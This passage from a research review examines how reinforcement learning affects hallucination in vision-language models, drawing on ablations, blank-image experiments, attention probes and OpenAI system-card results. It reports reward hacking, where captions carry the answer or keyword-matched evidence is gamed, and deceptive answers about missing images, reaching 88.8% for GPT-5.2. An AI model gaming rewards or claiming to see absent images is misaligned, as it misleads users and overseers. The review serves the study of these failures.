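To compute the caption reward, a text-only language model answers the question using the caption but not the image. The caption earns a reward if the answer is correct and nothing otherwise. For the question about the sofa, "A dog lies on a sofa" would probably fail and "A dog lies on a blue sofa" would pass.

This rewards captions that contain what the question requires, even if they are not faithful to the image. "A dog and a cat lie on a blue sofa" also passes, because the cat doesn't affect the answer. The model could even put its own answer into the caption, and the checker would only copy it. If the answer is easy to guess, a useless caption can earn the reward.

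The ablations show what each part contributed:

| Version | MMVU | VideoHallucer | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 65.6 | 50.8 | 88.7 |
| Without the caption reward | 63.3 | 48.6 | 86.6 |
| Without the planning and caption stages | 62.6 | 47.6 | 85.2 |
| With all questions instead of the selected half | 64.3 | 49.4 | 87.5 |
| Without the conflict term | 63.8 | 48.3 | 86.8 |

The caption reward added about two points on each test, and the extra stages added about one more. But even without them, the model scored 5.3 points higher on VideoHallucer than after plain GRPO, so the other two remedies account for much of the improvement there.

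Each remedy also helped about as much on MMVU, which tests knowledge and understanding, as on the two hallucination tests. The remedies may therefore have made training more effective overall. The ablations are stronger evidence for the method than for the claim that these three problems cause hallucination.

*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) describes a similar reward and reports 86.3% agreement between the checker and human judges on 979 samples. Both judged whether the text was sufficient to work out the right answer, so high agreement doesn't show that the text was true.

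*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that adding a reward for visual evidence increased reward hacking when a program checked the evidence only by matching keywords. The rate rose from 25.5% to 27.7% for a 2-billion-parameter model, and it also rose at every other size tested. The paper recommends using a vision-language model to judge the meaning of the evidence, or making visual checks a condition for any reward.

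### Learning from blank images

The mDPO experiment showed that preference training can work about as well without the images. Two research groups have since run similar tests of answer-only reinforcement learning.

In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL on geometry problems with GRPO. In some runs they replaced every training image with a blank one or a random image from another problem. They then tested the models with the correct images on four visual mathematics benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

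| Training images | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7 | 50.9 |
| Correct | 44.7 | 53.5 |
| Blank | 42.3 | 53.2 |
| Random | 42.5 | 54.2 |

Training on blank images produced half of the normal gain in the smaller model and most of it in the larger one. The larger model did best when trained on random images, although its 0.7-point lead could be chance. Much of what the models learned therefore did not come from the training images. They still used images when answering, however, since the normally trained 7B model's score fell to 30.7% when the test images were blank.

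*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the same pattern with grey images, which produced 52% of the normal gain in a 3-billion-parameter model and 78% in a 7-billion-parameter one. It also tested whether models could locate a named point in a plot and read its coordinate. Each question came with two plots with different right answers, and a model had to get both right.

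After 400 steps of training on geometry problems with real images, with the image encoder also being trained, the smaller model's accuracy on such problems rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but its accuracy at locating points fell from 45.5% to about 41%. This happened in both runs. Shorter training with a frozen encoder left its accuracy at locating points about the same, and the larger model improved slightly. Answer-only training can therefore damage a visual skill while benchmark scores rise, though it doesn't always.

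### When the task requires looking

Ye and colleagues then kept the same reward and changed the questions. They generated plots with labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. The question doesn't name the point, so the model has to find it in the image before it can read the value.

After training on plots with 8 or 12 points, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 42.5% to 87.5% on plots with 20 points. Training on the same questions with grey images produced almost no improvement. When the prompt also contained a caption with the information needed to answer, the model still earned nearly full reward during training. However, its gain after 30 steps was 12 percentage points instead of 32, because it could answer from the caption without learning to read the plot.

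A mixture of one-third plots and two-thirds ordinary questions produced more than 80% of the full gain at the same point in training, without lowering accuracy on the ordinary questions. Computer-generated plots are very different from photographs, but the experiment shows that rewarding correct answers can teach a visual skill if the answers depend on that skill.

This may explain a result that seems to contradict Pan and colleagues. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained three models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and rewarded only correct answers. CHAIR_s fell in all three, from 36.8% to 34.2%, 33.4% to 30.4% and 29.6% to 28.8%. The training questions were about the contents of images, and many required the model to find or correct a false statement, so the model usually had to check the image. The reductions are small, and the comparison doesn't include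 coverage, so the models may also have described less.

The remaining errors may have become harder to notice. Ten people looked at 100 false sentences from one model before answer-only training and 100 from after it, along with the images. They recognised 70% of the errors from before training but only 60% of those from after. With 100 sentences in each set, the difference could be partly chance, since some sentences are harder to judge than others.

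Jianhong Pang and colleagues penalised wrong answers more heavily on questions that people had also found difficult. If three of five volunteers missed a false claim, its penalty weight was 0.6. People recognised 77% of the trained model's errors. This is a useful addition to CHAIR, which weights obvious and convincing mistakes equally.

### Whether longer reasoning draws attention from the image

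When a language model generates a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much it draws on that token. These attention weights add up to 1. If the image tokens receive less of this total, the model may be relying more on the text, including what it has already written.

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. All eight hallucinated more on five tests of perception. Models that had supervised training before reinforcement learning did worse than those trained with reinforcement learning alone.

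The researchers also found that a reasoning model gave less attention to the image than the original model did, especially in the later layers, and more to the user's instructions. The image's share fell further as the reasoning got longer. Part of this fall may occur simply because every new word takes a share of the same total attention. A smaller share doesn't by itself show that the model has lost information from the image.

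To test the effect of length more directly, Chengzhi Liu and colleagues changed how long a given model reasoned. They calculated the average difference between its internal vectors in long and short chains of thought, then added a multiple of this difference to its vectors as it wrote. Accuracy usually rose with length at first and then fell. The best length was shorter for perception questions than for mathematics, but removing the reasoning altogether lowered accuracy on both.

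Among the 7-billion-parameter models, those trained only with reinforcement learning answered 60 to 63% of the perception questions correctly, using an average of 90 to 140 reasoning tokens. The two that had supervised training before reinforcement learning used 163 and 188 tokens and answered 56% and 59% correctly. This fits the idea that longer reasoning hurts perception, but the models' training data also differed. The researchers did not retrain any of the models under controlled conditions and call their conclusions about training observational.

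*Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) confirms that reasoning models attend less to the image and more to text than the models they were built on, and links this shift to hallucination. It also reports that a chain of thought without hallucinations almost always leads to an answer without them, which is a reason to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) noted in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* that attention to the image also falls in ordinary vision-language models. They therefore looked for an additional cause specific to reasoning models and found that invented content appeared mainly in steps where the model was making associations. If they are right, hallucination depends on the kind of reasoning as well as its length.

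### Game-playing agents

An experiment with game-playing agents found a small change in the opposite direction. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL in four environments:

- FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes
- EzPoints, where it combines two number cards to make 12
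- Sokoban, where it pushes boxes onto targets
- a simulated home, where it searches for an object

One copy of the model learned each game through GRPO, with rewards mainly for success. Another learned by imitating 2,400 expert games. Both then answered questions about still images from the games, such as how many holes there were or which number was on a card.

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on these questions by up to about 11 percentage points, although the reward was for playing, not for answering them. Supervised training on expert play did not improve accuracy, but this doesn't show that supervised training in general fails to improve perception. Supervised training directly on questions about the scene would be a fairer test.

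To find out what had changed, Ziqian Zhang and colleagues trained probes, which are small networks that predict the answer from a model's internal vectors. If a probe succeeds, the information is present and easy to extract. They probed the image encoder's output and a middle and a late layer of the language model at 11 points during reinforcement learning.

For the encoder, accuracy stayed between 66% and 69% in FrozenLake and between 21% and 24% in Sokoban. For the middle layer of the language model, it rose from 81% to 92% in FrozenLake and from 48% to 64% in Sokoban. The late layer also improved in both games. The training seems to have changed how the language model used the image more than what the encoder extracted from it.

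However, the encoder probe does not show everything the encoder extracts. In FrozenLake, the middle layer gave better answers than the encoder even before training. The language model gets its information about the picture from the encoder, so the encoder's output must already have contained information that the small probe could not use.

Attention shifted slightly towards the image. Relative to an average of 1 for all tokens, attention per image token rose from 0.340 to 0.358, while attention per text token fell from 2.70 to 2.66. To test whether such a shift could improve answers, the researchers added a constant to the attention scores of image tokens in the untrained model's later layers. Accuracy rose by 5.0 points in FrozenLake, 1.1 in EzPoints, 2.9 in Sokoban and 1.8 in the simulated home. The first three gains amount to about nine, two and four test images. The gains are consistent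 with the attention explanation but don't establish it.

The rise in attention doesn't directly contradict the earlier studies. The games, like Ye and colleagues' plots, required the model to look at the image. Most of the test questions called for a one-word or one-number answer, so there was little text to draw attention away.

Ye and colleagues also kept the image encoder frozen when they trained on plots, so the language model must have become better at using the same visual input. Both studies suggest that feedback can help a model use information the encoder already provides, but they give no reason to expect it to restore details the encoder has lost. That limit would also apply to feedback on descriptions. The game study did not measure hallucination in descriptions, so a model that counts holes more accurately could still describe a sofa cushion that is not there.

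### What OpenAI measures

The system cards that companies publish for commercial models report safety tests and usually describe training in general terms. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes one test closely related to visual hallucination. For this test, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. A model that answers as if it had seen the chart is making a claim with no visual support.

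The reasoning version of GPT-5 gave a deceptive answer in 9% of cases, compared with 87% for o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. According to the card, part of the training behind this result was to give GPT-5 tasks it could not complete, including requests with important content removed, and reward it for admitting this. The card gives questions about an unavailable image as an example of the problem.

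An answer-only reward encourages guessing, because a guess is sometimes right and admitting that the image is missing earns nothing. The large improvement suggests that rewarding admissions works, at least on a test so similar to the training. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the reward for admissions, so the exact contribution of that reward is unknown.

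The improvement did not carry over fully to later models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, compares the reasoning versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict output format | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| Missing image, lenient output format | 34.1 | 54.0 |
| Ordinary ChatGPT traffic | 7.7 | 1.6 |

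OpenAI explained that some prompts required a strict format, such as only an integer, and that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format over reporting that the image was missing. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that this can be only part of the explanation. The rate also rose by 20 points with lenient formats, and the strict format made almost no difference to GPT-5.1. The fall in deception in ordinary traffic shows that the model had not become more deceptive in general, but that figure covers many kinds of deception and doesn't isolate questions about images.

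The 9% for GPT-5 and the 34% for GPT-5.1 may not be comparable. The GPT-5 card describes the measure as the share of responses classified as deceptive, while the GPT-5.1 card describes it as whether the model attempts an answer.

### What the cards leave out

A model can pass the missing-image test and still misdescribe an image that is there. The cards' hallucination sections measure factual errors, which a grading model looks for using web searches, rather than errors in describing images. The image tests in the GPT-5.2 card check whether a combination of text and image leads the model to produce disallowed content. They don't measure invented objects, wrong colours or coverage.

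The cards disclose even less about training. Both state that the models were trained on public, licensed and user-provided data and learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but neither specifies how OpenAI trained them to interpret images or whether it used feedback on image descriptions. The GPT-5.2 card describes its safety approach as largely the same as before and does not explain what changed between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 that could have raised the missing-image rates. The documents therefore do not show whether grounding data or feedback on visual faithfulness affected the results.

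OpenAI continued its deception tests with GPT-5.4 Thinking in 2026, adding tests for asking for unnecessary confirmations and for using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources. Neither new test measures faithfulness to an image.
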